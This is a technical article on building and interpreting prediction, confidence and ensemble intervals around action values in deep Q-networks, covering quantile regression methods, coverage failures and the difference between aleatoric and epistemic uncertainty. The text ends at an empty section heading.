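# Prediction intervals over action values as uncertainty estimates in deep reinforcement learning

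## Action values, deep Q-networks and the meaning of an interval

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. The agent observes its surroundings, chooses an action, receives a numerical reward and observes what has changed. Value-based methods estimate, for each available action, how much reward the agent can expect from then on. The agent mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. In a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network produces these estimates, one per action.

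A deep Q-network (DQN) outputs an action value without indicating how reliable it is. It may output 4.2 for a situation it has encountered thousands of times, for one it has never encountered, and for one garbled by a faulty camera. Researchers have therefore put intervals around action values, often using tools from supervised regression, the task of predicting a number from labelled examples. They hope that a wide interval will indicate uncertainty. Whether it can depends on which of several quantities the interval is meant to contain.

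### Returns and action values

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. The environment is in some state $s$ and the agent takes an action $a$. The environment then produces a reward $r$ and moves to a next state $s'$, with probabilities that depend only on $s$ and $a$. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, $\pi$. Adding up the rewards that follow an action, with later ones counting for less, gives the return:

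$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. When $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps in the future counts for about 0.37 times as much as an immediate one.

The return is random, because the environment may be random and so may the policy. If the agent takes the same action in the same state twice, two different returns can follow. The action value, or Q-value, is their mean:

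$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[G_t \mid s, a]$$

The average runs over everything that can follow action $a$ in state $s$ when $\pi$ makes all the later choices.

A DQN gives the same number to two actions with equal action values, even if they differ greatly in risk. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates this difference in risk with a pair of return distributions.

Action values at successive steps constrain one another. For the best possible policy, with action values $Q^*$, the Bellman equation reads

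$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\right]$$

An action's value is the expected sum of its immediate reward and the discounted value of the best action in the next state.

### The DQN algorithm

Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) introduced the DQN in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* and trained it on seven Atari 2600 games. Its input is the last four screen images, each reduced to 84 by 84 grey pixels. The network has one output for each of a game's 4 to 18 valid actions, so a single pass yields every action value.

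Training turns the Bellman equation into a regression problem. Each transition $(s, a, r, s')$ supplies a label, the Bellman target

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta^-)$$

or simply $y = r$ if the episode ends there. Gradient descent then reduces the squared error $(y - Q(s,a;\theta))^2$. Here $\theta$ stands for the network's current weights and $\theta^-$ for an older copy of them. The network with the older weights is the target network. In the 2015 version of the algorithm, which van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) describe in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, training refreshes this copy at regular intervals and leaves it alone in between, so that the labels hold still for a while. The other main device is experience replay. The agent keeps its most recent transitions in memory (a million frames' worth in the original experiments), and each update uses a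 random batch of 32.

Training with squared error moves the network's output towards the mean of the labels and discards their spread. Mnih and colleagues replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative one with −1 during training, so an interval around their network's outputs would describe clipped rewards, not the game score. Their agent chose a random action with a probability that fell from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames, but the target assumes the best action at every later step. The returns that the agent collected in training therefore came from a different policy than the one whose value it was learning, so an interval for the return can be checked only if the policy is specified.

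The network receives pixels rather than the game emulator's internal state, so a sensor error can change its input while the true state stays the same.

### What the interval is around

An interval around a Q-value could be meant to contain the return that will follow the action, the expected return $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$, or the Bellman target $y$. The three intervals are easy to confuse because they centre on roughly the same number when the network is accurate, but they need quite different widths.

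The return has the most spread, because it accumulates the randomness of every future step. The target contains the randomness of one step only. After the first reward it substitutes an estimated mean for the rest of the future. For a fixed policy, and assuming exact values for the next state, the law of total variance gives the difference:

$$\mathrm{Var}(G_t) = \mathrm{Var}\big(r + \gamma Q^{\pi}(s',a')\big) + \gamma^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(G_{t+1} \mid s',a')\big]$$

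The first term on the right is the variance of the target, and the other term is the variance due to everything random that happens later. Suppose each reward carries independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ and nothing else is random. The target then has standard deviation $\sigma$, and the return has standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}$, which is about $7.1\sigma$ at $\gamma = 0.99$. An interval sized to cover the targets would be about a seventh as wide as one sized to cover the returns.

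The expected return is a fixed number that the agent does not know, and an interval for it can shrink towards zero width as data accumulate. *Value-Distributional Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luis, Bottero and colleagues, 2023) still gives it a distribution by treating the environment's unknown transition probabilities as random. The distribution of these probabilities reflects the data so far. Each draw from it gives one possible value, which is the return averaged over all the randomness of play under that draw. Many such draws make up what the paper calls the value distribution. It narrows as the agent gathers more data about the environment, whereas the return distribution settles at whatever spread the environment and the policy produce.

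Which quantity matters depends on the decision. Judging whether an action is too dangerous requires the spread of its returns, while deciding what to explore requires the uncertainty about its mean return. In *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) calculate how much reward an agent loses by confusing the two. Their agent repeatedly chooses between an action whose reward is 0 or 1 with equal probability and one whose reward is always $1-\varepsilon$, with $\varepsilon$ below one half. It already knows both reward distributions. It uses Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible value for each action and picks the action with the highest draw. If the agent samples from its beliefs about the means, it always picks the better action. If it samples from the return distributions, it picks the action with the random reward whenever that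 action's draw is 1, which happens half the time, and each such choice loses $\tfrac{1}{2}-\varepsilon$ on average. More experience doesn't help, since the agent has nothing left to learn about the rewards.

The spread of the targets can also be used in training. *WIMLE* (2026) proves that, for a value function that is linear in its features, weighting each target by the inverse of its variance gives the lowest-variance parameter estimates of any linear unbiased method.

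### Types of interval, coverage and width

A prediction interval is a range that contains a future observation, here a return, with a stated probability such as 90%. A confidence interval is a range for a fixed unknown quantity, here the action value. If one collected new data many times and computed a 90% confidence interval each time, about 90% of those intervals would contain the true action value. The Bayesian counterpart is the credible interval, a range that holds 90% of the posterior probability after a prior distribution over the action value is updated on the data. Only a credible interval lets one say that the action value lies in a particular computed range with 90% probability, given the prior and the model. An interval for the Bellman target is also a prediction interval, but it is for the next training label and is easily mistaken for an interval over returns.

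Coverage is the share of cases in which an interval contains the true value of the quantity being predicted. If a nominal 90% interval has an actual coverage of 70%, it is too narrow or in the wrong place. Good coverage alone does not make an interval informative. With clipped rewards and a discount factor of 0.99, every return lies between −100 and 100, so the interval [−100, 100] has full coverage but is the same in every state. Coverage can also average 90% while being far lower in some states. For an interval to work as a warning, its width (upper bound minus lower bound) has to be larger when the value estimate is less reliable.

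The interval's width reflects both aleatoric uncertainty, the spread in the return that remains however much data the agent collects, and epistemic uncertainty, doubt about the action value that more data would remove. Lockwood and Si (2022), in *A Review of Uncertainty for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trace aleatoric uncertainty to random rewards, random actions, and observations that are incomplete or follow from random transitions. In their examples, chess has none and poker has a good deal. Atari games are deterministic, so benchmark designers add randomness, for instance by making the game occasionally repeat an action regardless of what the agent chose. *Stochastic Actor-Critic* (2026) lists rewards, transitions and the policy as the sources of aleatoric uncertainty in a Bellman target.

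Whether uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic depends on what the agent can observe. *An Introduction to Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Henning, 2026) uses the example of a coin toss. If nobody measures the throw, 50/50 is the best possible forecast and the uncertainty is aleatoric. Once the throw is measured, physics determines how the coin lands, and the remaining uncertainty is epistemic because a model still has to learn the physics. Similarly, a single frame of the game Pong does not show which way the ball is moving, so the returns that follow identical frames would vary. The DQN's four stacked frames remove much of that variation, but they also give the network a larger input to learn from.

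### A coin toss with three intervals

If an action gives a reward of +1 or −1 with equal probability and then ends the episode, the return equals the reward and has mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

A range that contains only one of the two outcomes would be right half the time. Any 90% prediction interval must therefore stretch from −1 to 1, which gives it 100% coverage, and more trials cannot narrow it. The 90% confidence interval for the mean has a half-width of about $1.645/\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ trials. The two intervals compare as follows when the sample mean is 0.

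| Trials seen | 90% prediction interval for the next return | 90% confidence interval for the action value |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | [−1, 1] | [−0.16, 0.16] |
| 10,000 | [−1, 1] | [−0.016, 0.016] |

Osband and colleagues illustrate the same contrast with coin flips scored 0 or 1. As heads and tails accumulate in equal numbers, the belief about the probability of heads concentrates around 0.5, while the estimated distribution of outcomes concentrates at 0 and 1.

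In this one-step episode the Bellman target is the reward, so an interval for the target matches the one for the return. The two intervals differ if the toss comes one step later, after an action that gives no reward and always leads to a state where tossing the coin is the only action. The return is still +1 or −1, apart from the discount, so its prediction interval stays wide. But once the network has learned that the toss is worth 0 on average, the first action's target is 0 on every trial, and an interval for that target has no width.

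Epistemic uncertainty can vanish in the same way. Osband and colleagues consider an agent with a correct but uncertain belief about the value of a state, and an earlier state that always leads to it with no reward. The agent should be equally uncertain about the earlier state's value. If it instead fits its belief about the earlier state by squared error, treating the two beliefs as independent, the fitted uncertainty is exactly zero.

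The coin is an extreme case because it has only two outcomes. With normally distributed rewards of known standard deviation $\sigma$, the half-width of the 90% confidence interval is $1.645\,\sigma\sqrt{1/n}$ and that of the 90% prediction interval is $1.645\,\sigma\sqrt{1 + 1/n}$. In the prediction interval, the 1 under the root is the aleatoric part and the $1/n$ is the epistemic part. After four trials the prediction interval is within 12% of its final width, while the confidence interval is five times as wide as it will be after a hundred. So even a correct prediction interval is a poor gauge of how much data the agent has, although lack of data widens it a little. When the shape of the return distribution is also unknown, the interval's bounds are estimates with their own errors. *Online Inference for Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides confidence intervals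 for learned quantiles of the return.

### Why Q-values are harder than ordinary regression

The formulas for the coin assume independent observations of the quantity being estimated. This assumption is often nearly true in ordinary regression, where the labels come from an outside source, such as a record of house sales, and stay the same throughout training. A DQN's labels contain its own estimates, so they change as it trains.

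Fellows, Hartikainen and Whiteson (2021), in *Bayesian Bellman Operators*, show how this affects a Bayesian interval. Bayesian regression on action values assumes that each label is the true action value plus noise. A DQN-style method instead uses the label $r + \gamma \hat{Q}(s',a')$, where $\hat{Q}$ is the current estimate. The mean of this label is the right-hand side of the Bellman equation with $\hat{Q}$ in place of the true values, so the posterior describes uncertainty about that right-hand side. The paper proves that, as data accumulate, the posterior concentrates on the correct right-hand side for the given $\hat{Q}$, or on the closest function the model can represent, but $\hat{Q}$ itself may still be wrong. In the delayed coin toss, suppose the target network wrongly values the toss at 0.5. Every label for the earlier state is then $0.5\gamma$, and after ten thousand such labels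 the interval would be narrow despite the error. Fellows and colleagues address this by learning a $\hat{Q}$ that agrees with the posterior mean, so that the two satisfy the Bellman equation.

The labels also change during training, because each refresh of the target network changes the function that the online network has to fit. For this reason, *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes DQN as a sequence of regression problems. Past prediction errors are the natural basis for an interval's width, but they were measured against labels that have since been replaced. A DQN that trains mostly on situations from late in the game can also forget how to handle early ones, and Lockwood and Si conclude that longer training does not always reduce epistemic uncertainty.

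The training data are also correlated, because consecutive frames resemble each other and the agent's own choices decide which frames it sees. In an example from Mnih and colleagues, samples from the left-hand side dominate the training data when the best action is to move left, and the data shift when the preferred action changes. Experience replay breaks up the order within a batch but adds no new information. The $n$ in the confidence interval should count independent experiences, not frames or updates. If a hundred consecutive frames carry about as much information as one, then 10,000 frames amount to 100 trials, and the correct half-width in the coin example is 0.16, not 0.016. Shuffling also does not make old transitions exchangeable with those the agent will meet under a new policy, which is a problem for conformal methods that assume exchangeability.

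The maximum in the Bellman target does a different kind of damage. Suppose that four actions in the next state are all truly worth 0, and that the network's estimates carry independent errors spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1. The errors average out to zero, but the largest of the four does not: its mean is 0.06. In general, with $m$ actions and errors between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$, the target comes out too high by

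$$\gamma\epsilon\,\frac{m-1}{m+1}$$

on average, a result that van Hasselt and colleagues credit to work by Thrun and Schwartz from 1993. They add a lower bound that does not require independent errors. If all $m$ true values are equal, and the errors sum to zero with mean square $C > 0$, the maximum exceeds the true value by at least $\sqrt{C/(m-1)}$.

This error shifts an interval without widening it. If the coin toss gives its reward of +1 or −1 and then leads to the state with the four worthless actions, the labels will centre on about 0.06, ignoring the discount. After 10,000 tosses, a confidence interval of ±0.016 around that centre will typically exclude the true value of 0.

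Van Hasselt and colleagues found large overestimation on Atari when they compared DQN's average value estimates with the discounted returns that the trained agents actually obtained, using six games and six random seeds per game. The estimates consistently ended up well above the returns even though the games are deterministic, which they call "overoptimism in the face of apparent certainty". In two games the overestimation was so extreme that they plotted the estimates on a logarithmic scale, and scores fell when it began. Their remedy, Double DQN, uses the online network to choose the action in the target and the target network to evaluate it. This brought the estimates much closer to the true values, but *Deep Double Q-learning* describes the mitigation as partial.

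The size of the bias is related to uncertainty. According to an analysis in *ADDQ* (2025), overestimation is large where returns are noisy or samples are few. An interval ought to be widest in these states, but its centre is also most likely to be too high there.

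## Intervals from learned quantiles of the return

A DQN can provide a prediction interval for the return if it learns the return distribution and not only its mean, as distributional reinforcement learning methods do. The most convenient of these methods for constructing intervals learn quantiles. The quantile at level 0.05 is the value that the return falls below with probability 5%, so the quantiles at levels 0.05 and 0.95 bound a 90% prediction interval.

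### The distributional Bellman equation

Let $G^{\pi}(s,a)$ be the random return that follows action $a$ in state $s$ under policy $\pi$. It satisfies

$$G^{\pi}(s,a) \overset{D}{=} r + \gamma\, G^{\pi}(s',a')$$

where $\overset{D}{=}$ means that the two sides have the same probability distribution. The reward, the next state and the next action are all random here. Taking the mean of both sides gives the ordinary Bellman equation for $\pi$.

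In the delayed coin toss, an ordinary DQN's target for the earlier action is always 0. The distributional version's target is a distribution with half its probability at $-\gamma$ and half at $\gamma$, so it learns the spread of the return for the earlier action too.

A network cannot store an arbitrary distribution, so each method needs a finite approximation. C51, which Bellemare, Dabney and Munos introduced in 2017, fixes a row of possible returns and learns the probability of each. The designer has to know the range of returns in advance. Dabney, Rowland and colleagues (2017), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression*, turned this around. Their method keeps $m$ values, each with fixed probability $1/m$, and learns where they lie. Value number $i$ stands for the quantile at level

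$$\tau_i = \frac{2i-1}{2m}$$

which is the middle of the $i$-th of $m$ equal slices of probability. These midpoints minimise the 1-Wasserstein distance to the true distribution, meaning the average gap between corresponding quantiles.

### The pinball loss

To move an estimate towards a quantile of its labels instead of their mean, the training needs a loss that treats errors above and below differently. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Exploration* (2019) traces the idea to a 1978 paper by Koenker and Bassett. For a label $y$, an estimate $q$ and the error $u = y - q$, the pinball loss at level $\tau$ is

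$$\rho_\tau(u) = \begin{cases} \tau\, u & \text{if } u \ge 0 \\ (1-\tau)\,|u| & \text{if } u < 0 \end{cases}$$

At $\tau = 0.95$, a label above the estimate costs 0.95 per unit of distance and a label below it costs 0.05. For a continuous distribution of labels, the derivative of the expected loss with respect to $q$ is

$$-\tau\,P(y>q) + (1-\tau)\,P(y<q) = P(y<q) - \tau$$

This is zero exactly when a share $\tau$ of the labels lies below $q$, which makes $q$ the $\tau$-quantile. With $\tau = 0.95$, each label above the estimate raises it by 0.95 of a gradient descent step, and each label below lowers it by 0.05 of a step. These changes cancel when 19 labels in 20 lie below the estimate.

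The size of a push does not depend on the distance to the label, so the gradient stays large even when the error is tiny. Dabney, Rowland and colleagues suspected that this would hamper neural networks and also tried a smoothed version, the quantile Huber loss:

$$\rho^{\kappa}_\tau(u) = \begin{cases} w\,\tfrac{1}{2}u^2 & \text{if } |u| \le \kappa \\ w\,\kappa\,(|u| - \tfrac{1}{2}\kappa) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

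The weight $w$ is $\tau$ for labels above the estimate and $1-\tau$ for labels below it. Here $\kappa = 1$, so errors smaller than 1 incur an asymmetric squared loss, which no longer has its minimum at the quantile.

### QR-DQN

Quantile-regression DQN (QR-DQN) differs from DQN in its output layer, its loss and its optimiser. The network has $m$ outputs per action, $q_1(s,a), \dots, q_m(s,a)$, instead of one. With the 200 quantiles that Dabney, Rowland and colleagues used on Atari, a game with 18 actions needs 3,600 outputs. An update on a transition $(s,a,r,s')$ has four steps:

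1. The target network outputs $m$ quantiles for every action in $s'$. Their mean is the estimated action value.
2. The action with the highest mean becomes $a^*$.
3. Each quantile of $a^*$ supplies one label, $y_j = r + \gamma\, q_j(s',a^*)$.
4. The loss compares every label with every output for the action taken:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \rho^{\kappa}_{\tau_i}\big(y_j - q_i(s,a)\big)$$

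The $m$ labels act as equally likely samples of the return, and output $i$ moves towards their quantile at level $\tau_i$. With 200 quantiles, each transition yields 40,000 comparisons between outputs and labels. In the delayed coin toss with $m = 4$, the toss has quantiles −1, −1, 1 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the labels for the earlier action are −0.99, −0.99, 0.99 and 0.99, and its four outputs settle on those values under the plain pinball loss.

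For a fixed policy and the plain pinball loss, Dabney, Rowland and colleagues prove that a full round of exact updates multiplies the largest gap between two sets of quantiles by at most $\gamma$, so repeated rounds converge to the same limit from any starting values. They also trained 32 quantiles for 10,000 episodes in a small, windy two-room gridworld with a 10% chance of a random move. The distance between the learned distribution at the start state and 1,000 simulated returns fell during training.

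The Atari results are weaker evidence about intervals. QR-DQN reached a median best score of 211% of human level over 57 games, against 79% for DQN, but its agent picks the action with the highest mean and ignores the spread, so a good score does not require accurate outer quantiles. The version with the exact pinball loss scored slightly lower, at 199%.

The convergence proof also does not apply to a greedy policy, which changes as the estimates change. Suppose the next state has two actions, a safe one worth exactly 0 and the coin toss, which is worth 0 on average. Small errors in the two estimated means decide which action becomes $a^*$, and all the labels come from that action. The earlier state's interval then jumps between zero width and nearly [−1, 1], while its action value hardly changes.

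### Implicit quantile networks

*Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2018) trains a network that takes an observation and a quantile level $\tau$, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and outputs the quantile at that level for each action. The network encodes $\tau$ with 64 cosine functions and multiplies the image features by the result. Each update draws a new set of levels for the outputs and an independent set for the labels; eight levels in each set were enough for most of the long-term gain in score. A user can form an interval by requesting levels 0.05 and 0.95 directly, without a grid.

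Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression*, use the same technique to estimate the returns of a fixed policy from stored data, and point out that it avoids the representation error caused by using a fixed set of quantile levels. Accuracy then depends on network size and the amount of training, and is harder to judge from these than from the number of quantiles.

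### Reading an interval off the quantiles

With a fixed grid, the wanted levels usually fall between two outputs. Gan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon*, give a rule for an interval with nominal coverage $1-\alpha$. The bounds are the quantiles numbered

$$L = \left\lfloor \frac{m\alpha + 1}{2} \right\rfloor, \qquad U = m + 1 - L$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. For $m = 40$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, $(4+1)/2 = 2.5$ rounds down to 2, so the interval runs from the 2nd quantile to the 39th. Their levels are $3/80 = 0.0375$ and $77/80 = 0.9625$.

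| Quantiles | Bounds for a 90% interval | Levels | Probability between the levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1st and 10th | 0.05 and 0.95 | 90% |
| 20 | 1st and 20th | 0.025 and 0.975 | 95% |
| 40 | 2nd and 39th | 0.0375 and 0.9625 | 92.5% |
| 200 | 10th and 191st | 0.0475 and 0.9525 | 90.5% |

Rounding keeps the lower level at or below $\alpha/2$, so the interval can contain more probability than intended. This excess varies with $m$, so widths from networks with different numbers of quantiles are not directly comparable. With fewer than ten quantiles, $L = 0$ and no 90% interval exists.

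### Why the interval can miss its stated coverage

If the learned quantiles were exact, the rule would guarantee at least 90% coverage, but the intervals covered less than that in two experiments by Gan and colleagues. One experiment had two states, normally distributed rewards and 20 quantiles, and the other had a continuous state and a neural network with 30 quantiles. Both used a discount factor of 0.8 and a fixed policy, which are much easier conditions than Atari. Gan and colleagues attribute the low coverage to bias in the estimated return distribution. They correct the interval by conformal calibration, which sets the width from errors on held-out data.

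Part of the bias comes from the grid itself. In finite environments the quantile method converges, but Gan and colleagues note, citing a 2023 textbook by Bellemare, Dabney and Rowland, that its limit need not equal the true return distribution. A process with a single state that never ends makes the gap easy to calculate. Each reward is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, and $\gamma = 0.99$. The return then has standard deviation $7.1\sigma$, and its quantiles at levels 0.25 and 0.75 are $\pm 4.78\sigma$. A method with $m = 2$ learns exactly these two levels. By symmetry its estimates are $-q$ and $q$, and each label is $-\gamma q$ or $\gamma q$ plus the noise of one reward. The upper estimate stops moving when three quarters of the labels lie below it:

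$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\Phi\!\left(\frac{(1-\gamma)q}{\sigma}\right) + \Phi\!\left(\frac{(1+\gamma)q}{\sigma}\right)\right] = 0.75$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The solution is $q \approx 1.29\sigma$. An interval that should contain half of all returns contains about 14% of them, even with unlimited data. Each update replaces the next state's whole distribution with two points, which discards its tails, and this error accumulates over the long horizon.

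More quantiles reduce the problem. Cheng, Peng and Zhang (2026), in *Statistical Efficiency and Inference of Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, prove that, for a fixed policy, no quantile in the limit is off by more than

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\sup_{s}\,\omega_s\!\left(\frac{1}{2m}\right)$$

where $\omega_s(x)$ is the largest change in the true quantiles of state $s$ when the level changes by at most $x$. If the return is spread evenly over a range of width $w$, then $\omega_s(1/2m) = w/2m$. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the bound is a quarter of $w$ for 200 quantiles and $1.25w$ for 40, which guarantees nothing. This is a worst case, and actual errors can be far smaller, but it shows that 40 quantiles may be few when the horizon is long. *Quantile Q-Learning* (2025) describes a variant of the implicit network that learns expectiles alongside quantiles (expectiles are the counterparts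 of quantiles under an asymmetric squared loss). That variant provably reaches the true distribution as the number of estimated levels grows without limit.

The quantile Huber loss narrows the interval further when returns vary little compared with $\kappa$. Nearly all errors then fall in the loss's squared region, so the outputs converge to expectiles. For normally distributed labels, the outputs at levels 0.0375 and 0.9625 are 1.25 standard deviations from the mean, while the true quantiles are 1.78 away. The interval then covers 79% of the labels instead of 92.5%. Anyone who needs accurate coverage has reason to use a small $\kappa$ or the plain pinball loss, even if the agent scores somewhat lower.

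A neural network adds further errors. Its quantiles can cross because the loss doesn't tie the outputs to one another, so the output for level 0.3 may exceed the one for level 0.4. An interval between two misplaced outputs can be too narrow, and its lower bound can lie above its upper bound. *Quantile Q-Learning* mentions networks that enforce the right order. Sorting the outputs also restores it, but ordered quantiles can still be inaccurate. Dabney, Rowland and colleagues expect QR-DQN to overestimate action values much as DQN does, because it also selects the action with the highest mean. This would shift the entire interval upwards.

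### Confidence intervals around learned quantiles

A learned quantile is an estimate from limited data, so it can have a confidence interval of its own. Two papers, from July and November 2026, give such intervals for a fixed policy in an environment with finitely many states and actions.

The July paper, by Cheng and colleagues, assumes a simulator that supplies $n$ sampled rewards and next states for every state-action pair. The method builds a model of the environment from the observed frequencies and solves for that model's return quantiles. The sampling error is at most proportional to $\sqrt{m/n}$, up to a logarithmic factor, where $m$ is the number of quantiles. Using more quantiles raises this bound but reduces the bias of the grid. In two-state simulations with 20 to 100 quantiles, however, the sampling error hardly depended on $m$. Nominal 95% confidence intervals for a smooth function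 of the return distribution had 83% to 86% coverage at $n = 10$ and 93% to 95% at $n = 100$ in the same simulations.

*Online Inference for Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, the November paper, gives two ways to construct intervals from data that arrive one transition at a time. The first, random scaling, averages the successive estimates of a quantile and sets the interval's width by how much the running average fluctuated along the way. Its coverage is correct in the limit of long runs, at a time chosen in advance. The second tests candidate sets of quantiles. If a candidate is right, a share $\tau_i$ of the labels it implies should fall below its $i$-th quantile. The method accumulates evidence against each candidate as data arrive, and the interval spans the candidates not yet rejected. The coverage guarantee holds at all times simultaneously, so an experimenter can stop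 whenever the interval is narrow enough.

Both papers require that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and have a continuous probability density that is positive inside this range, which excludes the coin. They also exclude certain coincidences between quantile positions and the ends of the reward range. For data from a single run, the policy must keep returning to every state.

*Online Inference* tests its methods on RiverSwim, a small standard benchmark with six states in a row. Moving right succeeds 70% of the time and moving left 90%. Rewards average about 0.06, except for going right in the last state, where they average about 0.83. The policy goes right with probability 0.7, and the discount factor is 0.8. The quantity to be estimated is the tenth of 20 quantiles of the return in the third state, at level 0.475. The table gives results for nominal 95% intervals after 500,000 rounds, over 1,000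 repetitions. Online batch means, an existing method, estimates the variance from blocks of successive estimates.

| Data in each round | Random scaling: coverage (mean width) | Online batch means: coverage (mean width) | Valid at all times: coverage (mean width) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sample from every state | 96.4% (0.005) | 82.3% (0.002) | 100% (0.022) |
| One sample from a random state | 93.3% (0.010) | 76.7% (0.005) | 100% (0.049) |
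| Next step of a single run | 93.6% (0.013) | 59.1% (0.005) | 100% (0.056) |

The existing method gives the narrowest intervals and the worst coverage, especially on a single run, which is the kind of data an agent collects. Random scaling's coverage is close to 95%. The intervals that are valid at all times never missed the true value, but they are four to five times as wide as those from random scaling.

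All of these intervals cover the limit of the quantile method, not the corresponding quantile of the true return. In the example with two quantiles, such an interval would narrow around $1.29\sigma$ and exclude the correct $4.78\sigma$. The theory also does not extend to neural networks or to a policy that improves as it learns. Kuang and colleagues analyse deep networks, again for a fixed policy and with independent samples. They conclude that estimating the full return distribution takes no more data than conventional methods need to estimate its mean, but their result bounds the estimation error and does not provide a confidence interval.

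### Why return spread does not measure ignorance

Even with perfect quantiles, the interval would not show how much data the agent has. Osband and colleagues argue that training fits a return distribution to the distribution of the observed data, which is unrelated to the agent's uncertainty about the mean.

Before a network with 40 quantiles is trained on the coin that pays +1 or −1, its outputs depend only on its random initial weights and might all lie between −0.05 and 0.05. The interval is then at most 0.1 wide, although the agent has never seen a toss. After 10,000 tosses, the quantiles sit at −1 and 1 and the interval's width is 2, at least 20 times what it was, even though the agent now knows the action value to within about 0.016.

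Training on very little data does not produce a wide interval either. After a single toss that pays +1, the pinball loss is lowest when all 40 outputs equal 1, because a single label is its own quantile at every level. A network that fits this toss perfectly gives a zero-width interval that excludes half of all future returns. The loss includes only observations in the training data, so it does not widen the interval for other observations, where the width depends on how the network happens to extrapolate.

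The inventors of these methods accept the distinction. Dabney, Rowland and colleagues write that the return distribution is "not designed to capture the uncertainty in the estimate" of the value. Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues separate the intrinsic (aleatoric) uncertainty of returns from parametric (epistemic) uncertainty, and use the spread of returns to control risk. In one of their experiments on six Atari games, the agent ranked actions by the mean of the worst tenth of returns. Its average score was well above the ordinary agent's in Asterix and Assault but somewhat below it in Q*bert and Space Invaders. They leave open why caution helped, but suggest that it may keep the agent alive longer.

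This is a reason to learn return distributions, but not to use them as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Exploration* nevertheless uses them for exploration, where epistemic uncertainty is what matters. The spread of the coin's returns never shrinks, so an agent that explores by seeking wide intervals would keep tossing the coin forever unless something else reduced the weight given to the spread over time.

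The confidence intervals of 2026 answer this objection better, because they widen when data are scarce. *Online Inference* includes a 15-state model of blood sugar control in which a single run spends only about 0.55% of its time in severe hypoglycaemia. For a low quantile of the return from that state, the interval that is valid at all times had an average width of 0.276, compared with 0.019 when every state supplied a sample in each round. The ratio is about 15, close to the 13 that a $1/\sqrt{n}$ rule predicts for so few visits. An agent could therefore use the distance between two quantiles to measure risk and the confidence interval around each to measure ignorance, but no comparable interval exists yet for the quantiles of a deep Q-network.

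For deep networks, researchers have instead combined a return distribution with a separate estimate of epistemic uncertainty. That estimate can't come from a single set of quantiles, which can fit one toss as well as ten thousand. Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues cite 2017 work by Moerland, Broekens and Jonker as an early attempt to use both for exploration. Later methods compare the quantiles of two networks.

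## Intervals from disagreement between value networks

Training several value networks, called an ensemble, on the same task can provide a measure of epistemic uncertainty. The networks should agree on an action value where the data determine it, but they extrapolate differently where data are scarce. The spread of their estimates gives an interval for the action value.

### From several estimates to an interval

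Let $K$ networks estimate the value of one action in one state. Their mean and standard deviation are

$$\bar{Q} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} Q_k, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(Q_k - \bar{Q})^2}$$

The usual interval runs from $\bar{Q} - cs$ to $\bar{Q} + cs$ for some multiple $c$. A simpler alternative is the range from the lowest estimate to the highest. If five networks output 3.8, 4.0, 4.1, 4.3 and 4.8, the mean $\bar{Q}$ is 4.2 and the standard deviation $s$ is 0.38. With $c = 1.645$, the multiple that covers 90% of a normal distribution, the interval is [3.57, 4.83], while the range is [3.8, 4.8].

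Both intervals fall short of 90% coverage, even in the ideal case where the five estimates and the true value are independent draws from the same posterior. The true value is then equally likely to take any rank among the $K+1$ numbers, so it lies between the smallest and largest estimates with probability $(K-1)/(K+1)$. This probability is 67% for five networks and 82% for ten, and 90% requires 19 networks. The standard deviation of five numbers is also a rough estimate. If the draws are normal, allowing for this raises the multiple to 2.34 and widens the interval to [3.31, 5.09]. Actual networks are not draws from the exact posterior, so the coverage of their intervals is unknown until it is measured.

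The interval is for the expected return because each network is fitted to its labels by squared error, which averages over the randomness of individual returns. After 10,000 tosses of the coin that returns +1 or −1, networks trained on different resamples of the tosses give an interval of about ±0.016. This matches the confidence interval for the action value and contains none of the returns. The interval also leaves out any error that all the networks share, such as the upward bias from the maximum in the Bellman target.

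Some methods use only the upper end of the interval. *UCB Exploration via Q-Ensembles* (Chen, Sidor and colleagues, 2017) has the agent take the action with the highest upper confidence bound, $\bar{Q} + \lambda s$, so that it tries actions whose value is uncertain. Here $\bar{Q}$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of ten value estimates, and $\lambda = 0.1$. Under a normal distribution this bound is only the 54th percentile, so it works as a small exploration bonus and gives little information about coverage. The method scored highest of four DQN variants in 30 of 49 Atari games.

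### What makes the networks differ

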